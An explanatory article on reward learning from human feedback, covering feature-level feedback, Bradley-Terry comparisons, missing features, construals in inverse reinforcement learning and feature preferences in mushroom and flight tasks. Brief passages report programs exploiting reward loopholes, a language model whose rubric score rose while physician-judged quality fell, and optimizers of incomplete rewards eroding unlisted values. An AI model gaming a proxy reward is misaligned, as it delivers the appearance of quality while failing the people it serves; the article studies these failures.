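# How feedback on features builds the labeler's concepts into a learned objective

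## What feedback on features tells a learner, and what it assumes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to score higher. The rule that produces the reward is called a reward function. This rule is easy to write for a board game but hard to write for a comfortable drive or a helpful answer, and programs often find loopholes in rules that looked sensible. A common alternative is to have people, called labelers, judge examples of behavior, and then fit a reward function to their judgments. This learned function, called a reward model, stands in for the labelers' judgment during training. Companies train chatbots this way, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists further uses in robotics, games and image generation.

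In outcome feedback, a labeler judges whole outcomes without giving a reason ("this drive was better than that one"). A labeler can also give feedback on features, which are properties an outcome has to a greater or lesser degree, such as speed, color or politeness. This feature-level feedback usually carries more information per answer. It also ties the learner to the labeler's ontology, the set of concepts that person uses to describe the world, and the learner applies those concepts even in situations the labeler never saw.

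### Learning a reward from comparisons

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, wanted a self-driving car to adopt its user's taste in driving. They described each drive by seven features, among them the distance to other cars, the speed and the position in the lane. Write φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the values of the features over a whole drive, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for weights that state how much the user cares about each. The reward of a drive is the weighted sum:

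R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The designers fix the features beforehand, and the learner has to find the weights. It does so by showing the user two drives, A and B, and asking which is better. People make mistakes in such comparisons, more often when the two options are close, and the usual way to allow for this is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(labeler picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

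β measures the labeler's reliability. At β = 0 the labeler chooses at random, and when β is large, the labeler almost always picks the outcome with the higher reward. At β = 1, the labeler picks A 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher and 95% of the time if it is three points higher. The learner can search for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. Basu and colleagues instead keep a probability for every candidate set of weights and update these probabilities after each answer.

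If the labeler is perfectly reliable, the formula reduces to a linear inequality on the weights. Suppose there are two features, distance from other cars (φ₁) and speed (φ₂), and drive A scores 2 points higher than drive B on distance and 1 point higher on speed. If the labeler prefers A, then 2θ₁ + θ₂ must be positive. In the plane with axes θ₁ and θ₂, this rules out everything on one side of a line through the origin and leaves a half-plane of possible weights. That half-plane includes (1, 0), for someone who cares only about distance, (1, 1), for someone who cares equally about both, and (−1, 3), for someone who likes to drive close to other cars and likes speed much more.

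Now the learner must compare a new pair of drives, C and D. C keeps slightly less distance than D but is much faster, with differences (−1, 5). If every direction in the remaining half-plane is equally likely, 58% of them favor C and 42% favor D, so the learner is still more or less undecided about this pair after one comparison.

Each further comparison cuts away more of the possible weights. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures the ambiguity of a reward by the volume of weights that remain. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that this ambiguity shrinks exponentially when the cuts are random. If each comparison removes half of the remaining volume, ten comparisons leave less than a thousandth of the original.

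Real pairs are seldom placed well enough to make feedback on features unnecessary. If every faster drive in the data also keeps proportionally more distance, all the feature differences are multiples of (2, 1), and later comparisons add nothing to the first. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. In a small test world with a budget of five answers, they also found that comparisons left far more weights possible than full demonstrations of good behavior did, although demonstrations left more with unlimited data. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that because each comparison conveys so little, a learner can easily attribute the labeler's choice to the wrong property.

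### Ways to give feedback on features

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. A labeler who also picks the responsible feature out of seven can add up to 2.8 bits. Researchers have tried several ways to collect this kind of extra information:

- Naming the deciding feature. Basu and colleagues ask which feature is most responsible for the user's preference between two drives. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let labelers tick several "reason tags" from a prepared list, such as safe clearance, shorter path or smoothness.
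- Preferring one value of a feature to another. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which of two mushrooms they prefer, and then whether they prefer the size of the one or of the other, the color of the one or of the other, and so on. A related question in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) is in which of two situations a single named feature is "better respected". The answers teach the learner how to measure the feature in different contexts and leave its weight open.
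- Demonstrating a feature. The labeler guides a robot through a movement along which the feature steadily rises or falls, for example the distance to a delicate object.
- Highlighting evidence. The labeler marks the part of an image, or the words of a text, on which the judgment rests. The learner can then alter the rest and assume that the judgment would stay the same.
- Labeling concepts. For each example the labeler records which of a fixed set of named properties it has, such as the wing color of a bird, and the learner trains to predict those properties before it decides anything else.
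- Writing criteria. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria against which someone grades an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) a language model plays the labeler and writes the rubric itself, sorting the criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall".

Some feedback on features cannot be used alone. Kaufmann and colleagues describe information about what mattered as supplementary, because it has to refer to some other judgment. They also warn that people may find it harder to judge an abstract feature than to choose between two examples.

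Some evidence suggests that the extra information helps. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving. Two of the six concerned features. One gave a set of features a numerical score, and the other stated a preference for one set over another. These two generally gave the best results, with exceptions such as a swimming robot, where demonstrations did better. But the feedback came from a program, not a person. The program grouped similar situations into clusters and labeled each cluster with its average true reward, so the "features" came from the learner's description of the world. The experiment therefore tests feature-level feedback in the favorable case, where the labeler's and learner's ontologies agree.

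Feedback on features can assume which features exist, which of them count, and how they combine. A person who demonstrates a feature adds it to the list of features but leaves open how much it counts. A person who names the deciding feature accepts the list and says which feature on it counts. A person who writes a rubric settles all three, because the criteria are the whole list, anything left out counts for nothing, and the weights come with a rule for adding them up.

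### What it means that one feature decided

Suppose the labeler prefers drive A to drive B and adds that distance decided it. The simplest learner responds by setting θ₂, the weight on speed, to zero. This reduces the half-plane of possible weights to a single direction, θ₁ > 0. In the new pair, C has a little less distance and much more speed than D. The learner picks D, because every remaining choice of weights favors it.

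If the true weights are (1, 0), the learner is right, and the labeler's remark has saved it several more comparisons. If they are (1, 1), the learner is badly wrong, because C is then better than D by 4 points. The labeler's remark is still true in that case, since A beat B by 3 points, 2 from distance and 1 from speed, so distance did decide it. The learner's mistake was to infer "speed never matters" from "distance mattered more in this pair".

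Peng and colleagues discuss a version of this step. Their method treats every feature that the labeler doesn't mention as irrelevant and creates new training examples on that basis. The cautious way to do this, which they chose, is to swap only the values that occur in the pair at hand. Giving B's speed to A and A's speed to B turns the differences into (2, −1). The method assumes that the labeler would still prefer A, so 2θ₁ − θ₂ must be positive as well. Together with the original comparison, this implies that distance contributed more than speed did, which is about all that the labeler's remark literally means. The bolder way is to try every possible speed and assume each time that the preference holds. A wider range of speeds constrains θ₂ more tightly, and once the differences in speed reach 10 points, every remaining set of weights leads to the choice of D.

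| What the learner uses | Weights that remain | Share of remaining directions that favor C |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison alone | 2θ₁ + θ₂ > 0 | 58% |
| The comparison and the swapped pair | 2θ₁ greater than θ₂ and than −θ₂ | 41% |
| The comparison and a zero for speed | θ₁ > 0, θ₂ = 0 | 0% |

Under the cautious reading, both (1, 0) and (1, 1) remain possible. The remark shifts the balance slightly toward D, but the learner still has a question to ask.

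### Hard zeros and soft priors

A learner can also treat the remark as evidence that speed probably matters little. Statisticians would express this as a prior, which is the probability assigned to a claim before the next data arrive. Suppose two learners consider only the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1). After the remark about distance, one gives (1, 1) a probability of 5% and the other gives it zero. The labeler then compares C and D and prefers C.

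With β = 1, that answer has a 27% chance if the weights are (1, 0) and a 98% chance if they are (1, 1), so it multiplies the odds of (1, 1) by about 3.7. For the learner with the soft prior, the probability of (1, 1) rises from 5% to 16%, and three further answers of the same kind raise it to 41%, 72% and then 90%. For the learner with the hard zero, the probability stays at zero however many such answers it receives, because multiplying zero odds by 3.7 still gives zero.

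Suppose this learner holds θ₂ at zero and fits θ₁ to all the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. It can then account for the unexpected answers only by changing θ₁. One preference for A over B and two for C over D give a best estimate of exactly θ₁ = 0, and one more preference for C makes it negative. Although every answer was accurate, the learner has lost the one thing it had learned correctly. It now predicts that the labeler likes driving close to other cars, and it gets even the original pair wrong.

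Hard constraints cause the same problem when they come from ordinary comparisons. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a learner that discards every reward function that contradicts an answer, and prove that a single false answer permanently removes the true reward function. Their remedy is to assume that up to some fraction of each batch of answers may be false, and to discard only reward functions that contradict more answers than that. This is sensible for accidental wrong answers, but it would not fully cover the case above, in which the labeler answers truthfully and the learner reads too much into the answer, because that error is in the same direction every time.

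Nayak and colleagues let reasons softly influence the reward learned for a simulated off-road robot. Their neural network computes an internal summary of each path. One output uses this summary to predict the reward, and another uses it to predict the reason tags that the labeler ticked. Mistakes on the tags add to the training penalty with a weight of 0.2, so the reasons shape the shared summary, but no tag can force any part of the reward to zero.

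The results, from 350 labeled comparisons, are mixed. When the learned reward was added at a low weight to the task's own reward, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 66.7% of runs after training on comparisons alone, and in 73.3% with reasons added. Replacing the reasons with a penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards gave 75.0%, and using both gave 78.3%. At a higher weight, the penalty without reasons did best, with 81.7% against 73.3% for the combination. Three judges who did not know which system had produced which path gave a similar picture at the lower weight, where the preference rate was 33.1% for comparisons alone, 65.4% with reasons, and 68.3% with the penalty instead. Comparisons alone leave so much undetermined that almost any reasonable restriction may help, and Nayak and colleagues cannot say how much of the gain came from the labelers' concepts.

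Only a pair in which speed determines the labeler's choice can correct a soft prior. If the training data contain no such pair, a learner that assigns a 5% probability to speed mattering will behave almost exactly like one that assigns zero when deployed.

### How the features combine

The example so far has assumed a weighted sum, in which any feature can make up for any other at a fixed rate. Suppose instead that the labeler considers a drive only as good as its weaker feature. Let C score 4 on distance and 7 on speed, and let D score 5 and 2. Their weaker scores are 4 and 2, so C is better. If both distance scores drop by 3 points, C has 1 and 7 and D has 2 and 2. C is still very fast, but it nearly touches the other cars, so D is now better. The differences between C and D are (−1, 5) in both cases. A weighted sum depends only on those differences, so it ranks C and D the same way both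 times and gets at least one comparison wrong, whatever the weights.

Some preferences may not split into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no particular views about size, color or bounciness. Such a person would still answer questions about the features of balls, and the learner would still build a reward from those answers.

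The rule for combining a rubric's criteria has practical effects. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* define an essential criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response". In a weighted sum, however, an answer that misses an essential criterion loses only that criterion's points and can make them up elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model on medical rubrics using such a sum. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians. The researchers then grouped the training criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss, so that part of the loss came from how the criteria had been combined.

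### A feature that is missing from the list

A better prior or a better rule of combination still uses only the listed features, and the list may omit something the labeler cares about. (A labeler can also state a goal in concepts that the learner lacks altogether.) Suppose the labeler objects to hard braking, but no feature records braking. In one pair of drives with feature differences (2, 1), both drives brake gently, and the labeler prefers A. In another pair with the same differences, A brakes hard, and the labeler prefers B. To fit both preferences, the learner needs 2θ₁ + θ₂ to be positive and negative at once, which is impossible for any weights. If it allows for mistakes, the best fit is 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, which gives A and B equal probability in both pairs even though the labeler has been perfectly consistent.

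Asking for reasons makes matters worse here. If the form lists only distance and speed, the labeler has to tick a false reason. An "other" box would at least show that the list is incomplete.

A listed feature can hide for a while the fact that another is missing. If the fast drives in the training data are also the ones that brake hard, a negative weight on speed gives the right answers until a drive is both fast and gentle. Speed is then a spurious feature, meaning that it is correlated with bad drives in the data but doesn't make them bad.

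Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that even a learner that keeps a probability for every set of weights can't tell whether any of them is good. The probabilities have to sum to one over the available candidates, so they only show which candidate is best. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup, and a person keeps pushing the arm down because the cup should stay close to the table. The robot has no feature for the distance to the table, so an ordinary learner would take each push as evidence about something else.

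Bobu and colleagues propose estimating β, the person's reliability, along with the weights. If the person looks unreliable under every set of weights the robot can consider, the robot more likely lacks a feature, and it should give the person's input less influence on what it learns. In the braking example, the two contradictory answers would also push β toward zero. The method can signal that a feature is missing but does not supply it. It also becomes less effective as the number of features grows, because a robot with many features can usually find some combination that explains any single push tolerably well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may then mistake a missing feature for slight noise, and that only much more input from the person would reveal the missing feature. They tested the idea on arm movements with a small number of features.

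*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives reason to think that a missing feature can do harm even if the learner merely ignores it. In the paper's model, a person values a number of attributes of the world, the reward function covers only some of them, and resources are limited. Gains on the listed attributes can therefore come at the expense of the unlisted ones. For example, a reward for distance and speed doesn't penalize a car for wearing out its brakes. The paper works out the conditions under which a system that optimizes such a reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. It also finds that outcomes can improve if the reward can refer to the full state of the world, or if the person can keep revising it while the system runs.

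## A maze with an unnoticed shortcut: how choices can be misread

Recording only what people choose may avoid the faulty feature lists and combining rules that feedback on features can bring in, but it leaves the learner to work out people's reasons. The learner can get these wrong because people choose among the options they have noticed, and a choice alone doesn't show which options those were. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine someone who stands in the bike lane while waiting to cross a street. An observer who assumes this person knows about bike lanes could conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

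### A bakery behind unlocked doors

In the paper's main example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. Alice could cut through some of them because they are unlocked, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant.

Rane and colleagues turned the story into a set of grid mazes. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks of blue squares. The dark blue squares are walls. The light blue squares, called notches, are hard to tell from the rest of the block, but a person can walk through them. A demonstrator who understands notches uses them as shortcuts, and one who doesn't treats every block as solid.

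Suppose a demonstrator prefers the pink goal to the yellow one but doesn't understand notches. In one maze she goes to the pink goal because she can reach it without a notch. In two others only a notch leads to the pink goal, so she settles for yellow. The learner sees one trip to pink and two to yellow, and must infer the reward that would explain this behavior. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Her routes are a kind of outcome feedback, because taking a route amounts to preferring it to all the others without giving a reason.

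### Planning in a simplified version of the task

The demonstrator plans as if the maze had no notches. Rane and colleagues call such a simplified version of a task a construal, a term from *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021). Formally, a construal is a subset of the cause-and-effect relationships in the task, such as "walking into this obstacle stops me". Its value is the utility of the resulting plan in the real task, minus a penalty for each relationship included. For example, someone dragging a coffee table across the room might leave the couch out of their construal, which makes the plan simpler, but then stumble over the couch.

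Ho and colleagues tested whether people simplify in this way. They had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People mostly reported noticing the obstacles that were worth including according to the theory. In a follow-up, the theory also predicted which obstacles people remembered in mazes where some important ones lay far from the best route. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* finds that, besides usefulness, the way attention spreads over the visual field affects which simplified maze people form.

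### Inferring the reward alone, or the reward and the construal

Write R for the reward and T for the true rules of the maze, that is, what happens after each move. Standard inference assumes that the demonstrator plans with T:

P(R | routes) ∝ P(routes | R, T) · P(R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Joint inference treats the rules in the demonstrator's head, T̃, as a second unknown:

P(R, T̃ | routes) ∝ P(routes | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

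A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a demonstrator who thinks both goals are reachable goes to the less preferred one 10% of the time, and that one who thinks only one goal is reachable always goes there. The three trips then have these probabilities:

| Demonstrator | One trip to pink | Two trips to yellow | All three trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, understands notches | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
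| Prefers yellow, understands notches | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, doesn't understand notches | 0.9 | 1 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't understand notches | 0.1 | 1 × 1 | 0.1 |

Standard inference uses only the first two rows and gives yellow a probability of 90%. Joint inference uses all four rows and, if they are equally likely at the start, gives pink a probability of 83%.

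The simulations by Rane and colleagues, which used every step of the routes, gave the same result. Standard inference assigned a high probability to this demonstrator preferring yellow, while joint inference correctly identified the preference as pink. When the demonstrator understood notches, the two methods did about equally well.

Joint inference succeeds here partly because the problem is so small. Rane and colleagues programmed in the only thing a demonstrator might overlook, and they acknowledge that such a simple model would not be enough in real settings, which have far more features. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite an earlier proof that a learner can't recover both a person's reward and how the person acts on it from a single set of data just by seeking the simplest joint explanation. The learner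 needs some further assumption about the person.

In one simulation, a more flexible reward did not make up for leaving out the construal. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice. They gave a standard learner the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, as if the driver enjoyed it, and adjust the driver's randomness and patience. Even with the best fit, the fitted driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original had crossed about equally often. They could recover drivers' habits of attention from about 12 minutes of driving in realistic traffic scenes, but these drivers were also simulated and the learner already knew their rewards.

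### What 100 people inferred

Rane and colleagues also showed the routes to 100 people and asked them, in true-or-false questions, whether each demonstrator realized that they could walk through notches and whether the demonstrator preferred pink. In the difficult case, 70% correctly answered that the demonstrator preferred pink. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% got the preference right. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with joint inference and 0.76 with standard inference.

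A correlation over four points is weak evidence. The instructions also told participants that people might not be paying attention to the notches, so a goal could seem inaccessible. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this explanation once they hear it, but not that they would think of it unprompted. Even with the hint, 30% misjudged the difficult case.

In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and other colleagues argue more generally that AI systems must understand the world through the same concepts as people before anyone can try to align their values. They compare this to an adult and a young child dividing juice. The child lacks the concept of volume and thinks a taller glass always holds more, so the two may not agree on what is fair.

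The maze supports a weaker claim. The learner knows everything the demonstrator knows and also knows about the notches, but it wrongly assumes that she knows about them too. It therefore needs a model of her concepts, but adopting them would serve her badly, because a robot that thought the unlocked buildings were locked could never fetch Alice's coffee from the bakery.

### How large the damage can be

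To estimate the harm, Rane and colleagues compare what a learner achieves in the real task with and without modeling the construal. They borrow an upper bound on the gap from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*:

gap ≤ γ · |R|max · d / (1 − γ)²

γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay, and |R|max is the largest reward in a single step. The mismatch d compares the true rules with the construed ones. For each move, it adds up the differences in the probabilities of all possible results, and it takes the largest such sum anywhere in the task. It can range from 0 to 2.

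With a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the bound is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 9. The largest possible return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the bound allows a loss of 90% of it even though the mismatch is small. A mismatch of 0.1 might mean that a move succeeds 95% of the time when the person thinks it always does.

Rane and colleagues call the bound tight and conclude that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch. But the bound is only an upper limit, and the actual gap may be far smaller. Viano and colleagues support the claim of tightness with an example in which the gap is γd / (1 − γ). With the same numbers, that gap is 0.9, a tenth of the bound.

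The bound is useless for the maze itself. A step into a notch always succeeds in reality and never succeeds in the construal, so d is 2 and the bound is 180, even though no return can exceed 10. The bound would still be 180 if the only overlooked notch were in a corner that nobody had reason to visit. The simulated maze shows more directly than the bound does that large harm is possible, and the bound doesn't show that such harm is usual.

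Other theoretical work is similarly divided. Skalse and Abate find that a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behavior can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves a similar result, but identifies conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. In its experiments, more accurate models of people consistently led to more accurate inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, as the 2022 paper does, because two functions can be very close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders.

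### Options that the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes such errors in terms of the choice set, the options a person actually chose from. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

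They simulated different errors of this kind in small grid worlds containing lava. They measured regret, which is the true reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real options. Negative regret means the error helped.

| Was the best option open to the person? | Options the robot assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
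| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The errors in the first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that this happens when the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order. Every harmful error then has a counterpart that helps by the same amount, so the expected regret is zero. The demonstrator in the maze would choose differently if she knew about the notches, so the maze does not meet the first condition and belongs in the fourth row.

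The last row is the worst case because the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers. In one such case, the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes this less likely. This is reasonable advice for avoiding the worst case, but it doesn't help in the maze, where the learner's mistake is assuming too many options.

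A person comparing two finished outcomes can see both and still overlook the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both kinds produce votes near 50–50, so the Bradley-Terry formula assigns both a small difference in reward.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but A's advantages are subtle. People pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about each pair, yet the best Bradley-Terry fit puts B above A because B gets so much credit for its clear win over C. More votes of the same kind don't correct this. Xing found somewhat more inconsistencies of this kind than chance would produce in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena,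 where people compare chatbots' answers. Mixing different people and questions could also explain the excess.

### When the person's expectations are wrong

People who write down a reward themselves can also misjudge what will happen. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor who has mixed them up. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor will make the machine press the wrong switch. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for a learner to find.

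In the paper's example, nothing happens after a switch is pressed, so the supervisor has to reward pressing one switch or the other. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, the confusion about the switches would do no harm. Consistent with this, Mechergui and Sreedharan propose inferring which states the person expected the machine to reach or avoid, and asking about doubtful ones ("do I need to avoid this?"). In grid worlds of up to 144 squares, their method needed between 1 and 14 questions on average. It assumes that the machine already has a model of the person's mistaken beliefs about the task, and that the person and the machine describe the task's states in the same terms.

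### Asking about outcomes and asking about concepts

Suppose the learner has seen only the two mazes in which the demonstrator went to yellow. With the same 10% error rate as before, standard inference assigns a 99% probability to her preferring yellow, and more mazes of this kind would raise it further. Joint inference assigns 64%. The learner then asks whether she knew she could walk through the light blue squares. Under joint inference, the probability rises to 99% if she did and falls to 50% if she didn't, because in that case her two trips carry no information about her preference.

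So her answer about the concept only helps the learner judge whether her choices count as evidence of which goal she likes. To find out which one she likes, the learner still has to ask about outcomes, this time with both goals plainly within reach. It also has to identify notches as a possible problem before it can ask about them.

A learner can combine feature feedback with comparisons by telling the user which feature to focus on before asking for a comparison. Merker, Walker and Bobu tested this in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) with a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot named a feature that earlier demonstrations had left unclear, such as the distance to a person, and asked the user to focus on it when choosing between two movements. In a study with twelve participants, this significantly improved the learned reward and made the questions easier to answer. But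 the researchers told the robot which feature to name, so the study didn't test what happens when it names the wrong one.

Focusing on one feature also has drawbacks. In simulations with a single unclear feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. Someone who attends only to distance doesn't show how much distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another preferred to decide how to balance the features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not yet tested when or by how much.

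## Choosing mushrooms: asking which features decided a preference

Merker and colleagues had their robot name a feature before people chose between two movements. In most other work the person chooses first and then says what the choice depended on. Someone who gives one reason says nothing about the other features, so the learner needs some way to interpret the omission.

### Asking which feature mattered most

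After each comparison of two drives, Basu and colleagues asked the user which feature was most responsible for the preference. To learn from the answer, they needed a formula for how likely each answer is, given the user's weights. Write Δᵢ for the size of the difference between the drives on feature i. They assumed:

P(user names feature f) = exp(β θ_f Δ_f) / Σᵢ exp(β θᵢ Δᵢ)

Users mostly name the feature whose weight times difference is largest, and β again measures how reliably they do so. The formula works for features that the user wants more of. For a disliked feature, it has to use the absolute value of the product instead, as the paper does when it estimates β from people's answers.

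In the earlier example, drive A beat drive B by 2 points on distance and 1 point on speed. Users with weights (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3) all prefer A. A pilot study estimated β for feature answers at about 3.8. With that β, the first user would name distance almost every time, the second 98% of the time, and the third only 2% of the time. The answer "distance" therefore nearly rules out the third user but hardly favors the first over the second. This agrees with the cautious reading of the remark in the first section.

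Basu and colleagues simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights, who answered up to 40 questions each. Adding the feature question brought the learner closer to the true weights on all four of their measures, whether or not the users made mistakes. In the pilot study, people also compared drives more reliably when they were asked the feature question, with a β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. At those values, a person comparing two drives half a point apart would choose the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. Explaining a choice may make people more careful, but the program also picked easier pairs when it planned to ask about features, preferring drives that differed in only a few respects.

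Letting users answer "I don't know" also helped. In a simulation with one set of true weights, the probability that the learner assigned to nearly correct weights rose from about 0.6 to 0.8. Basu and colleagues then added such answers to the learner's model of the user, which should have raised the probability further, but it fell to 0.23. They suspect that their rule for choosing questions works badly with this more accurate model.

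Finally, ten students answered 20 questions of each kind and then judged the resulting cars in ten test scenes. They chose the car trained on feature answers 74% of the time. The study is small, but its participants judged by their own taste in driving. They still had to explain that taste in terms of the designers' seven features, and Basu and colleagues note that the method works only if users can interpret the features.

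### Learning from mushrooms and from their features

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced a task in which a guide advises people on which mushrooms to pick, and Peng and colleagues adapted it. In their version, mushrooms have six features (texture, color, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. Smell, for example, can be stinky, pleasant or neutral. A mushroom's reward is again a weighted sum, here of a score for each feature's value.

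The learner receives answers about whole mushrooms and about single features, and minimizes a joint loss:

loss = (1 − λ) · (loss on whole mushrooms) + λ · (loss on single features)

In both parts, the learner uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the probability of the person's answer, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The first part compares the total rewards of two mushrooms, and the second compares the scores of two values of one feature, such as pleasant and stinky. Of the settings that Peng and colleagues tried, λ = 0.5 consistently worked best.

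Feature answers can show that someone prefers pleasant-smelling mushrooms to stinky ones and tall mushrooms to short ones, but not how much height the person would give up for a better smell. Comparing two mushrooms gives some information about that tradeoff. If the person prefers a short, pleasant-smelling mushroom to a tall, stinky one, smell outweighs height in this pair.

Peng and colleagues also ask people to say which features mattered to their choice. The learner then swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two options, as in the driving example in the first section. Suppose a person prefers mushroom (0, 1) to mushroom (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, which might be poison content. Swapping the second feature gives (0, 2) and (10, 1), and the learner records that the person prefers (0, 2) to (10, 1).

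From the original comparison alone, the learner could conclude that the person dislikes the second feature and doesn't care about poison. The swapped pair rules this out, because someone with those preferences would have answered it differently. The remaining possibilities are all the rewards in which poison is bad and one unit of the second feature counts for less than ten units of poison.

Fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry formula goes further and sets the second feature's weight to exactly zero, whatever weight poison has. The two penalties together are smallest at zero, where the original pair and its swap pull the second feature's weight equally hard in opposite directions. The learner will ignore that feature unless other answers show that it matters.

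### Why the gain is largest when few features matter

In the first tests, a program gave perfect answers according to known reward functions. Two of these depended on one feature, two on three, and two on all six. Peng and colleagues measured how much probability the learner assigned to the truly best mushroom after a given number of comparisons. Comparisons alone did worst in every case. Feature preferences and swapping each helped, combining them worked best, and the advantage was largest when few features mattered.

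Part of the explanation is the number of labeled pairs each answer yields. If one feature out of six matters, the learner can swap or leave each of the other five, so a single answer yields up to 2⁵ = 32 pairs, including the original. If three features matter, it yields up to 8. If all six matter and the person mentions them all, the learner has nothing to swap, and any gain has to come from the answers about single features. The 32 pairs carry much less information than 32 separate judgments, since they all express the same claim that the other five features didn't decide the choice.

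Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove a related result for ordinary comparisons. With d features and n comparisons, the error of the best possible method is proportional to d/n. If only k of the features matter and the learner exploits this without knowing which ones they are, the rate improves to (k/n) · log(d/k). With 100 features of which three matter, and leaving constants aside, the error is proportional to about 10.5/n instead of 100/n. If a labeler correctly names the three features, the learner no longer has to search for them and only has to estimate their weights, though naming features has no such benefit when all of them matter.

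The benefit therefore depends on how many features people's preferences involve. Peng and colleagues expect most real preferences to involve only a few, but their second test used flight-booking data in which most preferences involved many. The data came from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). Each participant received a made-up set of preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, and told a partner in their own words which flight to book. Each feature's weight was one of five equally likely values, including zero, so on average 6.4 of the eight features mattered, and only about one set of preferences in 800 involved two features or fewer.

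Peng and colleagues sampled 20 sets of preferences with their descriptions and had the language model GPT-4 convert each description into a list of relevant features. A typical description was "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". It names two features, but four or five of the other six would usually have mattered too. The combined method still learned faster than comparisons alone. A likely reason is that people tend to mention the features with the most extreme weights, as Lin and colleagues observed, so the unmentioned features often mattered too little to change the choice.

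### Participants who received their preferences ready-made

Peng and colleagues then replaced the program with 36 people in three groups of twelve. One group compared mushrooms, the second also compared their features, and the third also described what was important. Everyone answered 30 questions, and the rewards learned from their answers confirmed the simulated results, again most clearly when few features mattered.

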